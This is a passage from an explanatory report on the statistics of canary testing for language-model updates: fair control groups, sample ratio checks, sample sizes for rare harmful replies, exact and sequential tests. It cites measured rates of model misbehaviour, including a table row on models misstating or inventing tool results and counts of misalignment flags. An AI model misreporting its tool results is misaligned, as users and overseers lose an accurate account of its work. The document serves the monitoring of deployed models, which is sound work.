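A newly started server has empty caches (stores of recently used data), so it may respond slowly whichever version it is running. Kayenta, a canary-analysis tool that Netflix and Google developed together, accounts for this by adding a third group. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that the operator starts a fresh copy of the old version, called the baseline, alongside the canary, typically with three servers for each. The system compares the canary with the baseline and leaves out the main service. Kayenta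 works with release software called Spinnaker, whose documentation page *Best practices for configuring canary* specifies that the baseline should match the canary in start time, size, and type and amount of traffic.

A small baseline makes the comparison less precise, however. If a canary with 5% of traffic is compared with an equally small baseline instead of the other 95%, both groups have to be about 1.9 times as large to give the same precision. Empty caches should mostly affect how fast a language model answers, not what it writes. An operator could therefore reasonably compare response times and crashes with the fresh baseline, and harmful replies with the whole control group.

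The hardware a model runs on can affect its answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and two of its three faults in August and September 2025 arose only on Google's TPUs. One of those two faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. If a canary had run on TPUs during that fault and the control group mostly on other chips, a good update would have looked broken. Giving both groups the same mix of hardware, or comparing them separately on each kind of chip, prevents this problem.

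Volunteers and employees are convenient early users, but they make a poor canary group if everyone else is the control. Volunteers ask for different things than other users do, and employees may not have the same product. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that its internal use of Claude Code did not at first reproduce the faults customers were reporting, and it promised to move more staff to the exact public build. A company that wants to start with volunteers can make the comparison fair by giving the update to a random half of them. The result then holds for volunteers but may not hold for the public.

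Exclusions cause a similar problem. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise, employees, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, among other traffic. A canary can use such a filter if it applies equally to both groups, but the results won't cover enterprise customers. The filter should also depend only on things the new model cannot influence. In a live comparison, the new model can influence attachments. If it asks for files more often, more of its conversations are excluded, and the rest are no longer comparable with the control's.

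The system prompt may change during the canary or at the same time as the model. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short and shipped it together with Claude Opus 4.7. When engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and retested, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. In a before/after comparison of the two releases, this drop would have appeared to come from the new model, even though the prompt caused it in both. The operator can keep the prompt fixed during the canary, or change it in both groups at once and record which version produced each reply. If the new model needs its own prompt, the canary tests the two together, and separating their effects takes four groups, one for each combination of model and prompt.

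### Checking the split

Many of these faults change the sizes of the groups. If the operator set a 5% split and the data contain a noticeably different share of users, something is adding or removing people. This is called a sample ratio mismatch. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's A/B tests have one. Microsoft's testing platform withholds a test's results until the test passes a check on the numbers of users.

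The check is a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts are from what the split should have produced. Suppose a company assigns 5% of two million users to a canary, so it expects 100,000 but finds 98,500. The statistic is 1,500² ÷ 100,000 + 1,500² ÷ 1,900,000 ≈ 23.7. Chance produces a value that large only about once in a million tests, even though the canary's share, 4.9%, is close to 5%. Microsoft's threshold is one in 2,000. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which tested a conversational assistant on users assigned at random, had 1,328 people in one group and 1,346 in the other. If the intended split was equal, the statistic is 0.12, which chance would often produce.

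A shortfall of 1.5% matters because the missing people are rarely typical. When Microsoft's MSN site tested a picture carousel with 16 cards instead of 12, engagement appeared to fall because some people used the new version so heavily that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them from the data. Once engineers fixed this, the result reversed. In a safety canary, the missing people might be those who disliked the new model so much that they switched back. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. That would be about 150 people in a group of 100,000, and the 1,500 missing users could include all of them. The check should count users rather than turns, because a new model can legitimately change how much people write.

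An A/A test compares the old version with itself to find faults in the whole procedure. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, recommend such tests and write that the analysis should always pass them. That is slightly too strict, since a check with α set at 0.05 should fail one A/A test in twenty. The operator can measure the actual failure rate by randomly dividing the users in last month's logs a thousand times and running the full analysis on each division.

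If the design effect is 2.9 and the analyst ignores it, the calculated standard error is too small by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.7. An alarm set at 1.96 standard errors then goes off at only 1.15 true standard errors, and about 25% of A/A tests fail instead of 5%.

Dividing old logs again cannot reveal a difference between servers, because both groups ran on the same ones. To detect one, the operator needs a live A/A test with the old model on the machines intended for the canary. An alarm that never went off would pass every A/A test, so Davidovich and Chamley also advise trying the analysis on a version known to be bad. A company cannot responsibly give users a model it knows is harmful, but it can add replies known to be harmful to logged data and check whether the alarm goes off.

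### What the old model leaves behind

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but users in both groups have already used the old model. A user in the canary may reopen a conversation in which the old model wrote the first thirty replies, or have memories that the old model compiled. The new model's behaviour then partly reflects the old model's, so a short canary may not show how the new model behaves once it has written the history itself.

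Williams and colleagues' simulations give an idea of how large this effect is. They had GPT-5.4 continue some conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2 and others begun with GPT-5.4. In the category with the largest gap, the two rates of misbehaviour differed by a factor of about 2.5. The two sets of conversations also came from different months, so carry-over may explain only part of the difference. An operator can check for carry-over by separately analysing conversations that began after the canary did. Memories are harder to exclude. New accounts have none, though, so a comparison among them is fair if the operator assigns them at random.

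Users adapt too. In Li's example of two models doing writing tasks, both give a usable answer to 90% of routine tasks, but the newer model succeeds on 70% of difficult tasks and the older one on 30%. The newer model's routine answers are also more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it difficult tasks next. By the second request, its success rate is 72%, against 83% for the older model, even though it is at least as good at both kinds of task. Similarly, a more capable model may attract riskier requests and so produce more harmful replies per 100,000 turns, even if it handles each kind of request more safely.

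Li distinguishes between a model's effect on a fixed set of prompts and its effect on the prompts it leads users to send. A canary measures the second, which is arguably the right quantity for deciding whether to release a model because it reflects what users will experience. However, it makes the cause of a problem hard to identify. Reporting the mix of requests in each group, and the rate of harm for each kind of request, separates the two effects. Comparing the groups on each user's first message after assignment also helps, since the new model has had no chance to influence that message.

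These effects take time to appear. People who have learned that the old model is bad at something will not immediately ask the new one for it, and others will try odd things in the first days out of curiosity. Analysts often discard the first days of a test for that reason. Li points out that this gives more weight to later prompts, which differ more between the two groups. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 from the 7th to the 21st day after its release, so a canary lasting only a few days would have fallen entirely within the period they left out.

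### Why last month's rate is a poor control

In their July 2026 paper, Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically vary more within one deployment than between adjacent ones. They used weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and measured each change as the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between adjacent deployments were larger than those within one.

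OpenAI's changes to system prompts may explain some of the variation within a deployment, and chance may explain more. The researchers sampled about 200,000 conversations over GPT-5's 14 weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, each week had about 14,000 conversations. At GPT-5's rate of 11.4 hateful replies per 100,000, that would be one or two cases a week. With so few cases, the ratios between weeks would be large even if nothing had changed.

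Any of these explanations could affect a before/after comparison, so it hardly matters which is right. Among the nine categories of disallowed content the paper tabulates for each release, the median change was a factor of 1.8 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and 1.3 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. A rise by a factor of 1.3 after a release is therefore weak evidence against the new model. Hateful replies rose by a factor of 3.3 with GPT-5.1, which is harder to attribute to timing.

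If a canary's share of traffic grows during the test, as it did in xAI's test of Grok 4.1, the comparison with the control group can turn into a before/after comparison. Suppose that an update gets 1% of traffic from Monday to Friday and 10% at the weekend, that total traffic is the same every day, and that the old and new models both give 10 harmful replies per 100,000 turns on weekdays and 20 at weekends. Four-fifths of the canary's turns then fall at the weekend, so its overall rate is 18 per 100,000, compared with about 12.7 for the control, and the update appears to have raised harm by 42%. If the operator instead compares the groups within each day and averages the daily differences, the result is zero.

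## How many conversations does it take to detect a rise in a rare harm?

Even with a fair split, two groups of users on the same model will almost never receive exactly the same number of harmful replies. The operator therefore needs enough traffic to distinguish a real rise from chance. For the harms that OpenAI measured in ChatGPT's traffic, the amount needed ranges from about ten thousand to several million turns in each group.

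### Deriving the formula

Suppose the old model gives harmful replies at a rate *p*₁ and the new one at a rate *p*₂, and each group has *n* independent turns. The number of harmful replies in a group has variance *np*(1 − *p*), which is about *np* when *p* is tiny. The observed rate is this number divided by *n*, so its variance is about *p*/*n*. The variances of the two rates add, so the standard error of the difference between the rates is about √((*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*n*).

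A two-sided test with α at 0.05 reports a difference when the observed one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true rise were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed rise would land above that line only half the time. For a power of 80%, the true rise has to be a further 0.842 standard errors above the line:

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (1.96 + 0.842) × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of turns in each group:

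*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The same formula appears in *Sample Size Rates*, McGill University teaching material that takes it from a 1991 handbook on field trials against tropical diseases. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a more general version that keeps the 1 − *p* terms and reduces to this formula when both rates are small.

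The 7.85 depends only on the error rates the operator accepts. The sum of the rates represents the noise. The difference is squared, so detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many turns.

The rarer a harm is, the more conversations it takes to detect the same relative change. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a hospital study, needed 229 patients in each group to detect a fall from 30% to 20%. With the same statistical settings, detecting a fall from 30 to 20 per 100,000 would take about 309,000 in each group.

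That study used a one-sided test, which checks for a change in only one direction and replaces 1.96 with 1.645. This cuts the sample by 21% and suits a canary, whose main purpose is to find harm. However, it also raises the share of harmless updates flagged as regressions from 2.5% to 5%. The share is only 2.5% in a two-sided test because half of that test's false alarms are apparent improvements.

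Clinical researchers often accept a power of 80%, but for a safety metric, missing a regression may well be worse than raising a false alarm. An operator could swap the two error rates by setting α to 0.20 (two-sided) and power to 95%. The multiplier rises from 7.85 to 8.56, so the canary needs only 9% more traffic to miss one regression in twenty instead of one in five. But one harmless update in ten would then set off a regression alarm on that metric.

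### What the published rates imply

The table applies the formula to rates from Williams and colleagues and to one hypothetical rise in unsafe assistance with self-harm. The last two columns are for a hypothetical service with 10 million turns a day that sends 1% of them, or 100,000, to the canary and compares them with the rest.

| Change | Rate per 100,000 turns | Turns per group, equal groups | Harmful replies expected, both groups together | Canary turns, 1% canary | Days |
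|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 65.0 → 206.8 | 11,000 | 29 | 8,100 | 0.1 |
| Hate, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 11.4 → 38.0 | 55,000 | 27 | 42,000 | 0.4 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 99,000 | 56 | 68,000 | 0.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 294,000 | 16 | 250,000 | 2.5 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 88.7 → 110.2 | 338,000 | 672 | 189,000 | 1.9 |
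| Harassment, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 56.0 → 63.4 | 1.7 million | 2,040 | 917,000 | 9.2 |
| Graphic violence, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 11.4 → 13.7 | 3.7 million | 935 | 2.0 million | 20 |
| Self-harm, hypothetical 20% rise | 5.0 → 6.0 | 8.6 million | 950 | 4.7 million | 47 |

These are minimums because they assume the grader makes no mistakes, turns are independent, and the operator looks at the result once, at the end.

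The column of harmful replies shows what determines precision. If a group produces *X* harmful replies, the typical error in its estimated rate is about 1/√*X* of that rate. A hundred harmful replies therefore give an error of about 10%, whether they came from ten thousand turns or ten million. The formula can be rewritten in these terms. If *R* is the ratio of the new rate to the old one, the number of harmful replies that the two groups together must produce is

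7.85 × ((*R* + 1) ÷ (*R* − 1))²

For any rare harm, the number of harmful replies needed to detect a rise doesn't depend on the base rate. Detecting a doubling takes about 71 harmful replies, a 50% rise about 196 and a 20% rise about 950. The base rate only affects how long the operator has to wait for them. The nearly sixfold rise in extremism takes only 16 harmful replies to detect, but because extremism is so rare, collecting them takes almost 300,000 turns.

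The number of flags also matters when judging published comparisons, such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Counts of 47 for Sol and 24 for Astra would be solid evidence of a difference. If the counts were only 4 and 2, a split at least that favourable to Astra would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Williams and colleagues graded about 200,000 production conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, which were too few to show whether the newer model was better or worse on self-harm. The measured rate of self-harm content fell by 26%, from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000, but those rates represent only about 10 and 26 harmful replies. The difference of 1.3 per 100,000 is smaller than its standard error of about 1.7. Of the nine kinds of disallowed content that the paper tabulates for each release, five changed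 between these models by more than 1.96 standard errors: hate, extremism, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, and violent wrongdoing. The other four changes, including those in self-harm and harassment, could easily be chance.

### How much a large control group helps

Most canaries are much smaller than their control group, so the two rates are not equally uncertain. If the control has *k* times as many turns as the canary, the variance of its rate is *k* times smaller, and the number of turns the canary needs becomes

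*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁/*k* + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

As *k* grows, the control's term shrinks toward zero but the canary's noise remains. When the groups are equal in size and their rates are close, each contributes about half of the noise, so even an infinitely large control would only roughly halve the number of conversations the canary needs. For close rates, LibreTexts' *More complex designs* multiplies the equal-groups figure by (*k* + 1)/(2*k*). This factor is 0.63 when the control is four times as large as the canary and 0.53 when it is nineteen times as large, as with a 5% canary.

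LibreTexts concludes that there is little to gain from a ratio above 3 or 4. In a medical trial, every extra person in the control group costs money. A canary's control traffic exists anyway, so the operator might as well use all of it if a cheap classifier does the labelling. If the grader is a large reasoning model, the limit of 3 or 4 makes sense again. To detect the 20% rise in self-harm content using all the control traffic, a 1% canary needs about 4.7 million canary turns and about 470 million control turns. If the operator graded only four control turns per canary turn, the test would need 5.7 million canary turns and 23 million control turns, which would make it a fifth longer but cut the grading by about 94%.

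### When the counts are small

The formula assumes that the observed difference follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a group has only a few harmful replies. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) shows how erratic rates of rare events can be with an example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, where there are about 10 interruptions per 100 virtual-machine-years. For one physical machine that hosts ten virtual machines for ten days, the expected number of interruptions is 0.03. In 97 cases out of 100, the machine's measured rate is zero. In the other three, it is about 365 per 100 virtual-machine-years, more than thirty times the true rate.

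They recommend an exact test, which takes the total number of failures in both groups and directly calculates the probability of the observed split between them. If the update changed nothing, each failure is equally likely to come from any unit of traffic, so a canary with 5% of the traffic has a 5% chance of containing each one. The number of failures in the canary then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The operator doesn't need to know the base rate, because the calculation doesn't use it.

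Suppose the two groups together produce 40 harmful replies. The canary should produce about two of them. The probability of five or more is 4.8%, and the probability of six or more is 1.4%. If the operator allows false regression alarms in at most 2.5% of cases, the alarm goes off at six harmful replies from the canary.

Fisher's exact test, which many statistics packages offer for two-by-two tables of counts, also treats the number of turns in each group as fixed. With a handful of harmful replies among hundreds of thousands of turns, the two tests give practically the same result.

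In this example, the usual formula based on the bell curve (the Wald test) reports improvements too readily and regressions more slowly than necessary. It estimates the noise from the observed counts, so a canary with no harmful replies appears to have almost no noise. An unchanged model has a 13% chance of producing none of the 40 harmful replies, and the Wald test would count every such case as a significant improvement. That false-alarm rate is five times what the operator intended. The test would report a regression only once the canary had produced seven harmful replies, which happens in 0.3% of harmless updates. Pandey and colleagues found that their binomial test and a version of the Wald test performed almost identically on simulated data with more events, but that the Wald test failed when one group had no events.

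Exact tests lose some power because counts are whole numbers, so the false-alarm rate usually can't be set to exactly 2.5% and has to stay below it. In the example, it is 1.4%. For the rise in hateful replies with GPT-5.1, an exact test with 55,000 turns per group has a power of roughly 75% instead of 80%.

With two equal groups, five harmful replies in the canary and none in the control are still not enough for an alarm, since the probability of all five falling in the canary by chance is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. A common compromise, the mid-p-value, counts only half the probability of the observed result, which here gives 1.6% and sets off the alarm. With this adjustment, the false-alarm rate can occasionally exceed the intended level. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) compares the power of its alternatives with that of Fisher's test using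 the mid-p-value.

For large rises, an exact test with a large control group can also need fewer canary turns than the formula suggests. If the control group shows that the old rate was 11.4 per 100,000, the alarm threshold depends only on how much the count varies at that low rate. An exact test would then detect the rise to 38.0 with about 24,000 canary turns instead of 42,000.

### What zero harmful replies prove

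A canary deployment often produces no harmful replies of a given kind. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If the complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30. The rule follows from the chance of seeing no cases in *n* patients when each has probability *p* of the complication. That chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when *np* is 3.0.

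If 20,000 canary turns contain no unsafe replies about self-harm, the rate is probably below 15 per 100,000. The old rate in the hypothetical case was 5 per 100,000, so the update could still have nearly tripled it. Sixty thousand turns without an unsafe reply would lower the upper limit to 5 per 100,000, but a model with the old rate would rarely achieve that, because it would produce an average of three unsafe replies in that many turns. This method is therefore most useful for harms that should not occur at all. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10 million turns, an operator would need 30 million turns without a failure, which would take the hypothetical canary 300 days.

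The rule also assumes that someone would recognise the harm on its first appearance. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten different new behaviours. With 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate they could rule out was 2.86 per 100,000, compared with 0.43 under the rule of three.

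In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the likelihood ratio to calculate how far a test result should change someone's mind. This ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a dangerous model has a harm rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.05%, a perfect score has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher rate a 43% chance.

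The same calculation works for a canary. Suppose an update has either left the rate of harmful replies about self-harm at 5 per 100,000 turns or doubled it to 10. Ten thousand turns with no such reply give a likelihood ratio of 0.61 for the doubling, and about 46,000 are needed to reduce the odds of a doubling tenfold. A single harmful reply in 10,000 turns raises those odds by only about 21%. In a canary of about 14,000 turns, one harmful reply is no evidence either way, and in a larger canary it is evidence against a doubling, because a model with the doubled rate should have produced more. An engineer who finds one appalling reply has good reason to investigate it, but that reply alone is weak evidence about whether the update made such replies more common.

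### Canary size, duration and exposure

An operator can collect 4.7 million canary turns slowly from a few users or quickly from many. The table shows the options for detecting the 20% rise in self-harm content. It assumes the imaginary service has 2 million users who each send five messages a day. Extra harmful replies are those that the canary's users receive because of the update.

| Canary share | Users in canary | Days needed, independent turns | Extra harmful replies | Days needed if turns from one user have a correlation of 0.01 |
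|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 47 | 47 | Never enough |
| 5% | 100,000 | 9.8 | 49 | 19 |
| 10% | 200,000 | 5.1 | 51 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 86 | 1.9 |

If turns are independent, a small canary does little to reduce the total harm of the test. The 1% and 10% canaries cause almost the same number of extra harmful replies because they need nearly the same number of turns. The 50% canary causes more because it leaves a smaller control group.

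The last column is less favourable to small canaries. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the design effect prevents the 1% canary's 20,000 users from providing as much information as 2 million independent turns, however long the test lasts. The 5% canary can provide that much, but only after 96 extra harmful replies, compared with 69 for the 10% canary. The exact figures assume that the same people return every day and that the correlation does not fade with time.

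LinkedIn found a similar pattern in ordinary product tests. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that testing on 10% of users for one week gave a much narrower confidence interval than testing on 5% for two weeks. Most of the colleagues they asked had thought the two-week test was more likely to reach significance. For almost all of LinkedIn's metrics, running a test for longer than a week added little. *SQR* also describes a change that reduces revenue by 1%. Testing it on 50% of users for two days would be enough to detect the drop. Testing it on 10% for two weeks would not be enough, and would lose more money.

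They advise treating the early stages of a rollout only as protection against disasters and moving quickly to the split that gives the most precise measurement, usually 50/50. The first half of that advice fits AI models well. Suppose an update raised the self-harm rate twentyfold, to 100 per 100,000. On the first day it would cause about 95 extra harmful replies in a 1% canary and 4,750 in a 50% one. The 1% canary would also detect the rise quickly, since an exact test after 5,000 turns, a little over an hour of its traffic, would have about 88% power.

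The second half is harder to accept when the metric is dangerous advice. A company can more easily justify risking 1% of revenue on half its users for two days than giving half its users a model that may handle suicidal people worse. But keeping the canary at 1% is also risky, because a week at that size will usually miss a 20% rise. If the operator then releases the update to everyone, all users will receive the worse model, with no control group left to reveal it. A middle course, such as 10% for a week, detects the rise in this example with about a third more harm than the independent-turns figure suggests.

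### Why an alarm from a small canary exaggerates

A canary that is too small will occasionally detect a modest regression by luck, and the regression will then look much larger than it is. Suppose the operator runs the imaginary canary for one day, with 100,000 turns, and the update has raised harmful replies about self-harm from 5 to 6 per 100,000. The control group is large enough to establish the old rate. An exact test sets off the alarm at 11 or more harmful replies, which happens about 4.3% of the time with this update and 1.4% with a harmless one.

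Those alarms go off only when the observed rate has more than doubled. The average count when one goes off is 11.8, so the rate appears to have risen by 6.8 per 100,000 when it has actually risen by 1.

When a test has low power, a statistically significant result tends to overstate the effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse or a type M (magnitude) error. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), the typical clinical trial in its data had a power of 13% to detect the true effect, and at that power a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation by Gelman and Carlin with a power of 6%, in which significant results were 9.7 times too large on average and 24% of them pointed in the wrong direction. *With Little Power Comes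 Great Responsibility* (2020) found the same problem in comparisons between language models, and it was worse with smaller test sets and more similar models.

Rolling back an update after an alarm can still be right, but the exaggerated estimate causes trouble when someone uses it to plan another test. The clinical guide describes a researcher who uses an inflated result from a small trial to calculate the size of the next one, which is then far too small and finds nothing. In the canary example, a team trying to confirm a rise from 5 to 11.8 would calculate that it needed about 285,000 turns per group, but confirming the actual rise would take 8.6 million. The second canary would almost certainly pass, and the team would conclude that the first alarm had been false. To avoid this, the operator can size the second test to detect the smallest rise that would matter for the release, which doesn't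 depend on the first canary's result.

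## How can results be checked continuously without multiplying false alarms?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the operator checks the result once, after the last planned conversation. Most operators check more often because results arrive hourly. If the canary has produced twelve harmful replies by day two and an equally large control group has produced three, the operator will not want to wait until day ten to stop. Stopping early protects users, but repeatedly applying a test designed for a single use and stopping when it shows a difference, known as peeking, raises the false alarm rate well above the stated α.

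### How quickly false alarms add up

Each additional look at the results increases the probability that a difference due to chance will appear significant at least once. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe analysed this problem in 1969, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for equally spaced looks. A nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. With a thousand looks it is 53%, and with no limit a false alarm is eventually certain. Ten separate tests would give a higher rate than ten looks, 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), because the looks share data, with Tuesday's data including Monday's. About half of the false alarms are apparent improvements, so an operator who looks ten times and reacts only to regressions would wrongly stop about one harmless update in ten.

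Testing after every observation produces even more false alarms. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 experiments at Netflix in which the two groups did not differ. They tested after each new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. One standard test reported a difference in 64 of the experiments, and another did so in 57. A sequential test, which keeps its false-alarm rate within a set limit even when the data are checked repeatedly, reported none.

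People look at results before a test ends even when they know the rules. Netflix's developers did this with Kayenta, the canary tool described earlier. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, researchers had analysed the results early in 33. Of the 38 trials whose researchers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

An operator under pressure to ship can also rerun a failed canary until it passes, which raises the chance of missing a regression. If each run has an 80% chance of detecting a harmful update, the update has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least one of three runs.

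### Planned looks and an error budget

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance how many times to check the results, and to require stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. Statisticians call this a group-sequential design. The table gives Pocock's thresholds for keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, and compares the sample size needed for 90% power with that of a single test.

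| Planned looks | p-value needed at each look | Maximum sample | Average sample if the regression is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.0294 | 110% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 121% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.0106 | 127% | 67% |
| 20 | 0.0075 | 133% | 67% |

A canary that would take ten days with a single test may take twelve with five checks if the update is harmless. If the update has caused the rise that the test was designed to detect, the canary with five checks ends after about seven days on average.

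The threshold can change from one look to the next. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares Pocock's constant threshold with the O'Brien–Fleming design, which is very strict at first and then loosens. With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming threshold rises from a p-value of about 0.000005 to about 0.04. Drug researchers like this design because an early success based on few patients is often wrong, and because the final test is almost as powerful as if there had been no earlier looks. For a canary, Pocock's thresholds are arguably better, because a false alarm delays the update, while a regression missed on the first day goes on harming users.

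Both designs fix the number of looks and the amount of data between looks, which is awkward when traffic varies. Alpha spending is more flexible because the operator only decides in advance how much of the 5% false-alarm probability to have used by the time a given fraction of the planned data has arrived. For a rare harm, this should be the fraction of planned harmful replies, since their number determines the precision. If the plan is to collect 200 harmful replies, a look after 50 uses 25% of the information, however many days it took to collect them.

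Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that used this method, with checks planned after 25%, 50% and 75% of patients. The trial stopped at the first check, after 174 of 690 patients, when the p-value was 0.004, below the threshold of 0.0125.

Drug trials also stop early for futility, when they are unlikely to find an effect. This does not add false alarms, but it reduces power. Stopping a drug trial for futility spares patients a useless treatment, whereas stopping a canary for futility releases the update to everyone, even if it has a regression that the test has not yet detected. An operator can avoid this risk by stopping early only for regressions and letting updates pass only at the planned end.

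The best number of looks to plan is less settled than the table suggests. Pocock found that testing after every pair of patients had no advantage over five looks except for detecting extremely large differences early. For monitoring drugs and vaccines already on sale, Silva and Kulldorff conclude that analysts should test as soon as any new data arrive. A canary deployment is closer to their setting than to Pocock's, because the operator collects the data anyway and most needs to find extremely large differences early.

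### A running score for rare harms

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which factories used to check production during the Second World War, needs no schedule. After each observation, it updates the likelihood ratio (introduced in the previous section) between two specific hypotheses. For a rare harm, the operator only needs to record which group each harmful reply came from, as in the exact test.

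Suppose the canary and control groups are the same size. If the update changed nothing, each harmful reply has a probability of 1/2 of coming from the canary. If the update doubled the rate of harmful replies, the canary produces two for every one from the control, so the probability is 2/3. A harmful reply is (2/3) ÷ (1/2) = 4/3 times as likely to come from the canary under a doubling as under no change, and (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3 times as likely to come from the control. The total evidence is the product of these ratios across all harmful replies. Adding their natural logarithms gives the same evidence as a running score that starts at zero, rises by 0.288 with each harmful reply from the canary, and falls by 0.405 with each one from the control.

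The error rates determine where to stop:

- roll back at ln((1 − β) ÷ α) = ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 2.77
- pass at ln(β ÷ (1 − α)) = ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95) = −1.56

A score of 2.77 means that the data are 16 times as likely if the rate has doubled as if it hasn't changed. Every sequence of events that ends in a rollback is at least 16 times as likely if the rate has doubled. A doubling leads to a rollback about 80% of the time, so a harmless update leads to one at most about 80% ÷ 16 = 5% of the time, however often the operator looks. All of that 5% is false regression alarms, compared with 2.5% in the two-sided tests of the previous section.

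Here is an invented run.

| Next harmful replies | Total so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 from the canary | 2 | 0.58 |
| 1 from the control | 3 | 0.17 |
| 3 from the canary | 6 | 1.03 |
| 1 from the control | 7 | 0.63 |
| 4 from the canary | 11 | 1.78 |
| 1 from the control | 12 | 1.37 |
| 5 from the canary | 17 | 2.81: roll back |

An operator who repeatedly applied an ordinary one-sided test at 5% would have stopped at the eleventh harmful reply, when the canary had nine and the control two. Wald's test only just reaches its stopping threshold at the seventeenth, when the split is 14 to 3, because it accounts for all the earlier chances to stop. In a test planned for exactly 17 harmful replies, a split at least that bad has a probability of only 0.6% if the update is harmless.

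On average, though, the sequential test is quicker. By Wald's approximations, it reaches a decision after about 23 harmful replies if the rate hasn't changed and about 34 if it has doubled. The true averages are slightly higher because the score usually overshoots the line. A single test with the same error rates needs a fixed amount of traffic, which would contain about 37 harmful replies in the first case and 56 in the second. The sequential test saves roughly a third of the traffic, partly because the operator accepts a 20% chance of missing a doubling. Cutting that chance to 5% requires lowering the pass line to −2.94, which roughly doubles the average length of the test for a harmless update.

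A pass means only that the data fit "no change" much better than "doubled", and four harmful replies in a row from the control are enough to produce one. An update that raised the rate of harmful replies by 20% would pass about 84% of the time. At a rise of about 41%, the score has no tendency to move up or down, and the update passes nearly two times in three. Wald's test always ends eventually, although *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that it never became common in clinical trials because it continues indefinitely when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. At a rise of 41%, the test would take only about 40 harmful replies on average, but a single run can last much longer, so the operator should set a maximum.

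The test also assumes that each harmful reply is separate evidence. Ten in a row from the canary trigger a rollback, and one determined user could provoke all ten. The operator can prevent this by counting only each user's first harmful reply.

### When traffic and group sizes vary

Lindon and Malek (2020) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* why counting events this way works even when traffic changes by the hour. They use Wald's example of two guns firing at a target at the same moment, so gusts of wind affect both equally.

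In a canary, let *s* be the canary's share of traffic and *R* the ratio of the new model's rate of harm to the old one's. The probability that the next harmful reply comes from the canary is

*sR* ÷ (*sR* + 1 − *s*)

Traffic volume and the base rate multiply both the top and bottom of this fraction, so they cancel. If harmful requests triple at the weekend, harmful replies arrive faster, but each still has the same chance of coming from the canary. When *R* = 1, that chance is *s*, so changes in traffic don't affect the false-alarm rate.

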